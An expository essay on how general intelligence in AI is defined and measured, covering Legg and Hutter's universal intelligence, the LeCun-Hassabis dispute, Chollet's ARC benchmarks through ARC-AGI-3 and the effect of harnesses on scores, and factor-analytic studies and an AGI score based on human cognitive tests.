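On an ordinary computer, no interesting environment can be described in only one bit, so Deep Blue does badly. But a milder form of the problem remains. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those of 100 bits or less determine almost the whole score. An agent could therefore fail in nearly every environment and still score highly, though it would have to cope with a huge number of simple ones, which no chess program could do.

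### The choice of reference machine

A and C could swap complexities because the length of a program depends on the language. Kolmogorov complexity is relative to a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs. If the machine's language has a built-in command for environment C, the program for C is short. Any such machine can imitate any other by using a translation program, so an environment's complexities on two machines differ by at most the length of that program.

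For some purposes, the choice of machine is therefore harmless. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that for an ideal predictor of sequences, changing the machine alters the limit on the number of mistakes only by a constant. In the intelligence score, however, complexity is an exponent, so a difference of 2 bits, as in the example, changes a weight by a factor of 4. A difference of 100 bits changes it by a factor of about $10^{30}$.

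Legg and Hutter saw the problem in 2007 but expected it to be minor for highly intelligent agents, so long as the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any agent a computer can run, some reference machine brings its score as close as one likes to the maximum. They choose a machine that gives most of the weight to an environment that runs normally while the agent behaves in a prescribed way, but gives no further reward once it does anything else. If the prescribed behavior is to do nothing, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. The same method can push AIXI close to the lowest possible score if it was built for a different reference machine.

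In a simpler case, Leike and Hutter put 99.9% of the weight on an environment where the first action alone determines the reward. An agent that happens to take the right first action scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001.

These machines are contrived, but nobody has found a working definition of a "natural" machine that would exclude them. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller to weight all machines by how easily they can imitate one another, which failed because no stable set of weights exists. Requiring a short translation into some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still choose the standard. In practice, a tester would use an ordinary programming language, and a good general learner would probably score higher than Deep Blue in any of them. But the ranking of two strong agents with different skills could depend on the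 language, just as slightly different rewards could have reversed the ranking of the specialist and the generalist, and people mostly argue about cases like that.

### Turning the formula into a test

Even with a fixed reference machine, nobody can compute the score. Establishing an environment's complexity requires ruling out every shorter program that might describe it. Some of those programs never finish running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which ones. A programmer can show that an environment takes at most 300 bits to describe, but usually can't show that it takes exactly 300. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter compare this to testing for randomness, where no set of tests can establish that a sequence is random, but people still test sequences for patterns and learn something from the result.

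Legg and Hutter suggested generating programs at random, treating each as an environment, and weighting the agent's results by the program's length. Leonid Levin's complexity measure, which also accounts for running time, could replace Kolmogorov complexity. José Hernández-Orallo had already used Levin's measure in the 1990s for the C-Test, which consists of letter sequences. In "a, d, g, j", the next letter is m, and the complexity is 9. In "a, a, z, c, y, e, x", two sequences alternate, the next letter is g, and the complexity is 12. According to Legg and Hutter, people's results on the C-Test were reasonable, but the test measures only prediction because the test-taker never acts on anything.

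In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe added action with their "anytime" test, in which a program generates interactive environments. The AGI Society notes that the design suits agents of very different abilities and speeds. The examiner can stop at any time and still have an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. In 2011, they and their colleagues gave a simplified version to a small group of people and to Q-learning, a basic learning algorithm, and the people and the algorithm did about equally well. The environments may have missed most of what people are good at, or Legg and Hutter may have been right to suspect that people are not especially good at learning in arbitrary environments.

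The formula cannot be applied directly to the chatbots of 2023, 2025 or late 2026. Legg and Veness, who tried to approximate the measure for simple learning programs, call it unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, adds that it fits poorly where there is no clear environment, goal or reward, as when a system generates a picture. This objection was reasonable for the chatbots of 2023, which mostly answered one message at a time. It is weaker for the agents of late 2026, because a tester could describe an environment to them in text, report the reward as a number and let them act. The result would still be hard to interpret. A chatbot could do badly in a randomly generated game and still be very useful, because almost nothing it has learned about law, medicine or French would help it there.

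### Is anything generally intelligent?

Legg and Hutter took "a wide range" to mean every environment that a computer can simulate. If generality requires success across that whole range, then nothing is generally intelligent, including humans. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument in December 2025 in *EP20* (2025) of the podcast The Information Bottleneck. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his example that people are terrible at chess because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves. Fast Company (2025) quotes him giving a deeper reason, that people seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine the problems beyond them.

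The chess example is about level of skill rather than breadth. A person who loses to a computer at chess has still learned to play it, along with thousands of other things. The argument about unimaginable problems is stronger. There are $2^{300}$ possible pictures made of 300 black or white pixels, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Most ways of sorting these pictures into two groups follow no pattern, so a learner could only memorise the group of every picture, and there is not enough matter to store the list. Any learner, human or artificial, will therefore fail at almost all such tasks. But nobody needs to do them, and tasks without a pattern have such a high Kolmogorov complexity that they hardly affect Legg and Hutter's score.

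People who deny that general intelligence exists often cite the "no free lunch" theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all methods of searching for a best solution do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, and a similar result holds for learning. Suppose, for example, that a learner sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of zeros and ones and has to predict the third. If the first two are 1, 1, the string must be either 110 or 111. When all strings are equally likely, no prediction rule can do better than random guessing, whatever the first two digits are.

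So a learner needs some assumption about the problems it will meet, and an assumption that helps with some problems hurts with others. The theorem still allows a learner to do well across a world with regularities. If whatever has happened twice tends to happen again, then 111 is more common than 110, and a learner that expects repetition will beat one that doesn't. Legg and Hutter had already argued in 2007 that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because they do not weight all environments equally.

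Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder, Hassabis accepted that any practical system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and large AI models are approximately such systems. He also found it amazing that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented everything from chess to the 747.

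The theoretical part of this reply would also apply to a home computer from 1985, which could run any program given enough time and memory, yet nobody thinks it was generally intelligent. Being able to run any program does not mean being able to find the right one for a new problem. The point about chess and aircraft is better evidence, and Yudkowsky and Soares rely on it too. LeCun and three co-authors answered Hassabis in February 2026, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They wrote that with finite memory, time and attention, people can handle only a sliver of all possible problems. That is true, but Hassabis had more or less granted it. The two men also agreed that the AI of the time was not at human level. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and that LeCun did not think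 large language models would lead there.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Judah Goldfeder, LeCun and their co-authors want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has it if it can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills. They think a definition should describe something feasible, use "general" consistently and allow people to measure progress. They consider Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no system with finite resources can be strong in every computable environment. This would be a good objection if Legg and Hutter had set a goal, but they offered a scale, which can be useful even if no system reaches the top.

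Part of the case for specialisation is that if a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. This assumes that effort spent on one task does nothing for the others, but learning to read, for example, helps with thousands of other tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks have something in common, and can hurt when they compete for the same capacity. Their main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and they doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry could match it.

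Since then, general systems have become strong at some specialised work. GPT-6 Astra can browse the web and write software, and it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, according to OpenAI results listed by the AGI Society. A dedicated mathematics system might still do better or cost less, but the score suggests that a general system need not be mediocre at specialised tasks.

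Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that models like those behind chatbots are a poor route to adaptable intelligence, because errors accumulate as their output gets longer. If each step has a 1% chance of error, the chance of making no errors in $n$ steps is $0.99^n$, which is 37% for 100 steps and under 1% for 500. This calculation assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. The agents that searched for new enzyme systems reviewed one another's work, so errors did not have to accumulate in this way.

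The definition of superhuman adaptable intelligence reintroduces some of the problems Goldfeder and colleagues wanted to avoid. It again compares systems with humans, and by including "any task humans can do" it requires more breadth than many definitions of AGI. It also includes useful tasks outside the human range, but Goldfeder and colleagues don't define "useful". A tester measuring the speed of learning must also choose which new skills to test, because a system could learn languages quickly and physical skills slowly.

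### Generality over which tasks?

In January 2026, Angshul Majumdar argued in *The Relativity of AGI* that the claim "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies a distribution of tasks (a list of possible tasks with a probability for each), a way to measure performance, and how much time, memory, computing power and data the system may use. Majumdar then sets out nine requirements for the system, including breadth, learning within a task, transfer from old tasks to new ones, and detecting when it is likely to fail. A system could meet all nine for one distribution but not for another.

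The proof is very short and compares two distributions, one containing only a task the system does well and the other only a task it does badly. In the worked example, the specialist is perfect if every task is A and useless if every task is B. This establishes that generality is relative to a set of tasks. But nobody would accept a single task as a test of generality, so the proof doesn't show whether two reasonable, broad distributions would give different answers.

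Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can make a system no longer count as AGI, but the theorem behind this claim is weaker. Suppose a system must succeed on 95% of tasks, and succeeds on all the tasks in the current distribution. It would fall short only if more than 5% of the probability moved to tasks it fails. A tiny change could disqualify only a system that was already close to the limit. On this account, chatbots' success shows competence on the prompts and benchmarks that people have written, and supports no claim about tasks in general.

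Most people who use the term AGI would be satisfied with a system that was competent at the tasks of our own world. That world has stable physical laws, objects that stay where people leave them, and other people who want things, so what a learner finds out in one place often helps in another. A system that could exploit those regularities as widely as people do would be general in the sense Hassabis meant, even if it failed at nearly every task a mathematician could define. The no-free-lunch theorem does not rule out such a system, because the tasks of our world are not a uniform sample of all possible tasks.

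Deciding which tasks to include is still difficult. A tester 20,000 years ago who drew up a fair sample of human tasks would have included tracking animals, making tools and settling quarrels. The people of the time would have done well, but the tester could not have told from their results that their descendants, with much the same brains, could learn to fly aircraft.

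## Chollet and the ARC tests: learning new skills as efficiently as people do

The tester of 20,000 years ago would have learned more by teaching people something unfamiliar and seeing how quickly they picked it up. François Chollet, then at Google, proposed much the same approach for machines in 2019. Developers can "buy" skill, as he put it, by giving a program unlimited practice or writing knowledge of the task into it. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, beat champions after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. But within days of the public being able to play against it, some players found ways to beat it reliably.

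Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. The same inference fails for a program built only to play chess. *On the Measure of Intelligence* contrasts two old ideas of what AI is for. Marvin Minsky wanted machines to do what would require intelligence if people did it. Chollet sides with John McCarthy, who named the field and, in a later researcher's paraphrase, wanted machines to "do tasks they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand".

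### Priors, experience and difficulty

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a scope of tasks, meaning whatever range of tasks the tester cares about. For each task, the calculation uses three quantities:

- $P$, the system's priors, is the share of the solution that it already contained when it started.
- $E$, its experience, is the useful information it gained from practice. Seeing the same example twice adds nothing.
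- $G$, the difficulty of generalisation, is the share of the solution that does not follow from the simplest rule that fits the practice examples.

Leaving out some weights, the system's efficiency on that task is

$$\frac{G}{P+E}.$$

The full formula also accounts for how skilled the system becomes and how much the task matters, then averages over the tasks in the scope.

Suppose two programs learn to play a new card game equally well, so a test of their final skill would rate them equal. For this game, $G$ is 0.6. The first program started with little relevant knowledge ($P = 0.1$) and needed little practice ($E = 0.2$), so it scores 2. The second started with more knowledge ($P = 0.4$) and needed much more practice ($E = 0.8$), so it scores 0.5.

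Chollet defines all three quantities through Kolmogorov complexity, so this score, like Legg and Hutter's, cannot be computed exactly. But he considers only the range of tasks that humans can learn, not every computable environment, so his definition avoids LeCun's objection that nothing is general over all possible problems.

Chollet's formula does not count knowledge itself as intelligence. A chatbot that already knows contract law shows no intelligence, in his sense, by answering a question about it, even if the answer is valuable to a law firm. Many people would find that odd. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that "the sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" comes down to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of it. That position is reasonable, and it is enough to justify the ARC tests.

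ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that now runs Chollet's tests, uses the ratio to set a threshold for AGI. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it counts a system as AGI if the system can learn "any skill a human can" as efficiently as a human does. The definition does not specify which human, and people differ a great deal in how fast they learn.

### A grid puzzle

The paper of 2019 came with a benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Here is a made-up puzzle, smaller than the real ones, with digits for colours and 0 for an empty cell. It has two examples:

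$$\begin{bmatrix}0&3&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&3&0\end{bmatrix}\qquad\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\2&0&0\\0&0&4\end{bmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\2&0&4\end{bmatrix}$$

The solver must complete this one:

$$\begin{bmatrix}6&0&0\\0&0&1\\5&0&0\end{bmatrix}\rightarrow\;?$$

The first example fits several rules. Coloured cells might move down two rows, the whole grid might flip upside down, or things might fall to the floor. In the second example the 2 moves down only one row and the 4 stays where it is, so falling is the only one of the three that still works. The new grid adds a complication that neither example showed, because the 5 lies in the path of the 6. Most people will assume that solid things don't pass through each other, and will let the 6 land on top of the 5:

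$$\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\6&0&0\\5&0&1\end{bmatrix}$$

The two examples are the solver's experience. The idea of solid objects that fall is a prior, and the blocked path makes generalising difficult. Chollet tried to restrict the priors to those humans have from birth or early childhood, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, so that a person and a machine would start from roughly the same place. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers should not help much.

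People find these puzzles fairly easy. Two people tried the private tasks of the first test and scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report. For the second test, ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two of them solved. The foundation therefore says that humans can solve 100% of the tasks, but a typical person would not necessarily solve them all, because a task could qualify even if eight of the ten people who tried it got it wrong.

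### From 2019 to 2025

For five years the first test remained hard for language models. During a public competition in 2024, the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% (ARC Prize, 2024). Scores were much the same on a separate leaderboard that let entrants use the largest language models and about a thousand times the computing budget, so at that point bigger models and budgets helped very little.

Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 87.5%. Maginative's *The ARC Prize will Become a Nonprofit that Benchmarks AGI* notes that o3 needed a great deal of computing power and still fell short of people on tasks that children master quickly. The score was a sharp break from earlier results, but the computing power it used counts against o3 on a definition that includes efficiency.

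ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It used the same kind of grid with harder rules, and scores were much lower. Language models without extended reasoning got 0%, and reasoning systems got less than 10%, according to ARC Prize (2025). By this measure, neither the chatbots of 2023 nor the reasoning models of early 2025 were close to general intelligence. Systems reached high scores much sooner than they had on the first test. In December 2025 the start-up Poetiq reached 75% on the public tasks, for under $8 per task, by putting its own software around OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) treats this as a sign that engineers had optimised for the test, which is the kind of skill engineered for a particular test that Chollet had set out to exclude.

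Entries to the 2026 competition had to run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

### Games without instructions

The grid puzzles give the solver all the information at once. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared on 25 March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games on a grid, with no instructions or stated goal, so the solver has to work out what to do by playing. The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs* explains that the games, like the puzzles, assume only basic ideas, such as cause and effect or the fact that hidden objects still exist, and leave out language, trivia and cultural symbols.

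A player sees a screen showing a small square in a maze, with a patterned tile in one corner and another at the far end. Pressing a key moves the square and shortens a bar at the edge of the screen. When the square crosses a certain mark, the pattern in the corner rotates. After some wandering, the player finds that the square can enter the far tile only if the two patterns match, and that the game restarts when the bar runs out. The next level keeps these rules and adds another.

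To complete such a game, a player must explore, learn how the game works, infer the goal, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize lists these as the four abilities the test measures. It scores players by how many actions they take on each level, compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. A program that tries everything until something works will therefore score badly even if it finishes. At launch, ARC Prize squared the ratio of human actions to the player's actions, so an agent that took ten times as many actions as the human baseline got 1% for the level instead of 10%. A score near zero could therefore include some levels that the agent had completed inefficiently.

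At the launch, the best AI systems scored 0.26%, according to ARC Prize (2026). ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% that spring and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. By July Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%.

### Forgetting between moves

GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model that July, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The score puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem in mathematics, and finished a Pokémon game. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI attributes the low score to the official harness, which it says kept making the model forget.

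A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), explains that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past actions and some short notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh on each turn. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and compressed a long history instead of losing the start of it. In OpenAI's runs, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

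When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on hidden games with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The other, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

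| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

More thinking generally made the runs cheaper, because Astra then needed fewer actions and so fewer calls to the model. On 96% of levels it took fewer actions than the median human tester. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that it took about half as many on average, and that ARC Prize had expected machines to remain clumsy at unfamiliar puzzles even after they could solve them. According to ARC Prize, Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning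 moves.

Results from later models have confirmed this. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness. According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%. ARC Prize's table of results shows how differently the same models score on the three tests, though it doesn't list the harness used for each score.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
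|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, solves most of the hard grid puzzles but almost none of the games. So the third test measures something the first two don't measure, though part of this gap may come from the harness.

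### Is it the model or the system?

Astra can score 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness, so anyone describing how intelligent it is has to say whether they mean the model alone or the model with its harness. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to the harness. With the adapter and the reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7%, 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the standard harness. On games that both versions solved, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and were about 3.7 times as fast. Constantin also notes that a widely shared comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared scores from different harnesses.

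That correction is right, but the title goes too far. GPT-5.6 Sol also had its reasoning preserved and its history compressed in OpenAI's July runs, where it scored 38.3%. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. Astra did far better than Sol in both setups, so the improvement can't all have come from the software around the model.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind give further reasons for judging the whole system. They argue that the parts of a modern AI system may be hard to separate, and that the human brain is itself made of connected modules. We don't disable people's memory when we test their reasoning. They also acknowledge that tools can undermine a test. If a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz no longer measures what it remembers. They propose giving human participants the same tools.

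This reasoning supports using the adapter for ARC-AGI-3. The human testers remembered their thinking from one move to the next, and nobody considered this an unfair advantage. With the standard harness, Astra was like a player who forgets everything after each move except a few notes. A score under those conditions is still useful for comparing models, because every company's model faces the same handicap, but it is a poor way to compare a model with people.

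Other harnesses deserve more suspicion because they add what Chollet calls priors, not just memory. An adapter that preserves reasoning adds only memory and contains no information about the games. By contrast, Tufa Labs' "The Duck", which won an early prize in the ARC-AGI-3 competition, turns each game into Python variables so that a small model can treat it as a coding problem, according to ARC Prize. Its designers had worked out in advance what sort of problem the model would face, so some of the intelligence in the result is theirs.

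Many entries lie in between. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes a system built on an open Chinese model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, running on a single graphics card. The agents test guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of actions, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many complementary choices in design and training rather than a single trick. The procedure is much like what a careful person would do, but the agents, unlike a person, did not have to devise it themselves.

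### Why full marks don't prove AGI

OpenAI's president described Astra as the arrival of AGI, but ARC Prize made no such claim about its own test. It says the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. Under ARC Prize's definition, a system that does badly at something most people learn easily is not yet AGI, but doing well closes only that gap, and others may remain. The definition covers *any* skill a human can acquire, including nursing, carpentry and calming a frightened child, and a few hundred levels of silent grid games test only a small part of that range.

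A high score on the earlier tests doesn't establish that a system is generally intelligent. A network with only 7 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far too small to hold a conversation, reached about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and won the top paper award in ARC Prize's 2025 competition. In 2026 a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, got 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Nobody would call either of them generally intelligent. Both are narrow systems that are good at grid puzzles, even though Chollet designed the puzzles to reward general learning.

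A more serious difficulty is that the test counts only the experience an agent gains during a game, while Chollet's formula also counts the knowledge it started with. That term, $P$, includes only knowledge that forms part of the solution. For a tile-matching game, it would leave out a chatbot's knowledge of Shakespeare but include what it had learned from practising on thousands of other tile games, which a developer can generate. ARC Prize guards against direct memorisation by keeping its test games hidden, but it can't hide their general style because 25 of the games are public. OpenAI does not publish its training data, so outsiders can't tell how new these games were to Astra.

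Humans bring relevant experience too. Most adults have played video games, and all of them have spent years moving objects around, so it would be unfair to demand that the machine start from nothing. The test compares humans and machines that are both well prepared, and nobody has measured how prepared either is.

### Moving the goalposts

AI researchers have long complained that critics change the standard whenever a machine meets it. The writer Pamela McCorduck described critics who respond to every success, such as a program that plays checkers, by saying that this isn't thinking. Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that when people build a chess program, the intelligence is in the process of building it, so critics are right not to find it in the program itself. He says a task could demonstrate a machine's intelligence only if it were "a meta-task involving skill-acquisition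 across a broad range of tasks".

This answer works for chess but not for ARC-AGI-3, which is meant to be just such a meta-task. Astra's developers did not know the hidden games, and the model worked out the rules by itself. Anyone who accepts Chollet's 2019 argument has to count that as evidence of intelligence, and can only question how broad the range of tasks was.

In the spring of 2026, when every leading model scored below 1%, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The best score then rose to 99.9% in less than six months. ARC Prize has not withdrawn that claim, and when it announced its 2026 results, it compared the abilities the games require with those behind recent mathematical work, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced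 with Claude.

Changing the test is part of ARC Prize's method. The foundation looks for tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI, and holds that AGI will have arrived when nobody can find any more of them. On that view, each new test continues the search without changing the standard. The search is biased, since each test targets whatever current systems do worst. Tests chosen this way will show a gap between humans and AI at every launch until the last one, and they don't measure how much AI can already do. The speed at which each gap closes is more informative. The first test lasted about five years, the second less than two and the third less than six months.

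The next test may be harder to defend. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, and Faisal writes that it will aim at an "invention gap", with tasks that require genuinely new ideas. If an untrained adult can do the tasks in an afternoon, the new test will follow the same principle as the old ones. But if the tasks require invention that few people ever manage, the test will move the goalposts by comparing machines with exceptional humans, and a system could fail it while learning every ordinary skill as fast as an ordinary person.

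### Whether the learning lasts

A person who has played twenty of these games is usually better at the twenty-first, because they have learned to try every key first, to watch for a bar that is running down, and to suspect that two similar shapes belong together. Astra, as 虎嗅网 points out, invents a notation for one game and discards it afterwards. The standard harness also keeps notes only within a single game, so Astra would start its hundredth game with the same abilities it had at its first.

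Whether this matters for the definition is debatable. If acquiring a skill means quickly becoming good at a new task, Astra acquires the skill, and forgetting it later is a separate defect. An agent that can relearn a game in a few minutes may not need to remember it. But many human skills take years to learn and build on one another, and a surgeon, for example, can't relearn anatomy before each operation. If the "any skill" in ARC Prize's definition includes surgery, an AGI must keep what it learns. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or within a single conversation, and say that an adaptable system should retain new knowledge and skills over time.

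A harness might supply some of this. Files can be kept between games as well as between turns, and the agents in Frieder's system already save scripts for later use. A tester could let an agent play fifty unfamiliar games in a row with one permanent notebook, do the same with human players, and see whether they need fewer actions per game as they go. If the agent improved as much as the people did, the objection about forgetting would be much weaker for skills that can be written down in a notebook, which probably don't include surgery.

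## Scoring AI with human cognitive tests: the AGI score and DeepMind's profiles

The ARC tests concentrate on one ability, learning something new. Psychologists who test people usually measure a wider range of abilities. A typical battery has a dozen or so short tests, in which people might define a word, find the next shape in a pattern, or repeat a list of digits in reverse order. People who do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call this tendency general intelligence.

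Spearman's explanation, the single factor *g*, fits in one line. If $x_i$ is a person's score on test $i$, measured from the average, then

$$x_i = \lambda_i\, g + e_i .$$

Here $e_i$ is whatever is specific to that test, and the loading $\lambda_i$ measures how closely the test follows $g$. Two tests then have a correlation of $\lambda_i \lambda_j$, and $g$ accounts for a share $\lambda_i^2$ of the differences in scores on test $i$. If a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 and a pattern test 0.7, their correlation is 0.56, and $g$ accounts for 64% of the differences in vocabulary scores.

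This kind of general intelligence is about differences between people. If everyone had the same abilities, test scores wouldn't correlate and $g$ would vanish, but people could still build rockets. So a high $g$ differs from the ability that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, which nearly all humans share and chimpanzees lack.

Later psychologists found that scores on some tests correlate more closely than *g* alone would predict. Raymond Cattell separated reasoning about new problems from knowledge already acquired, and John Horn added further abilities. In 1993 John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test results and arranged human abilities in three layers. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which combines their work, has *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Fourati notes that nearly all major IQ tests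 now follow this model. Psychologists still disagree about what *g* is. Kovacs and Conway, for example, argue that scores correlate because the tests draw on overlapping mental processes, with no single general ability behind them.

### A general factor in language models

Several researchers have looked for a similar factor in AI by treating each language model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found an average correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Their general factor, which they called "artificial general ability", had an average loading of 0.81, so it accounted for about 66% of the differences in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor behind 75% of the differences among 156 models on ten benchmarks.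 *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks.

The percentages depend heavily on which models and benchmarks the researchers chose. In the smallest of these studies, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, but the correlation between a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge was only 0.04. In an earlier analysis of 29 models, published in 2023, Ryan Burnell and others found three factors instead of one: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

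Even a very strong factor need not mean what it means in people. If a psychologist tested children aged 4 to 18 together, vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed would all correlate, because older children tend to do better at all three. Language models differ from one another at least as much, since some were trained with thousands of times more computing power than others. Ilić and Gignac found that larger models scored higher on their factor, but size explained only a quarter of the differences. The scores may also correlate because the benchmarks are too alike. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* draws that conclusion from its own result and recommends adding more basic and more distinct tests.

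*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes much further. It presents as a theorem that the general factor in models comes from correlations in the training data, the design of the network and quirks in how models process text, and therefore has nothing in common with human *g*. The paper asserts this in mathematical notation but does not prove it. Some of those causes may well be real, but nobody has shown that they are the only ones, or that schooling and reading play no similar part in human scores.

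Factor studies can also only detect abilities in which models differ. If every model scores zero on a test of remembering what happened last week, that test correlates with nothing and drops out of the analysis, however important the ability is. To find what all current models lack, researchers have to start with a list of human abilities and test each one.

### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes that approach, defining AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the prominent language-model critic Gary Marcus, and Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists behind the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. They wanted a fixed definition because the criteria for AGI kept shifting as machines met them, and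 they used the human mind as their guide because it is the only undisputed example of general intelligence. They left economic value out of the definition, pointing out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

Their AGI score gives up to ten points for each of ten abilities, and 100% means AGI.

| Ability | An example of what it involves | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
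| General knowledge | knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | finding the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solving problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | working out the unstated rule for sorting a pack of cards | 0 | 7 |
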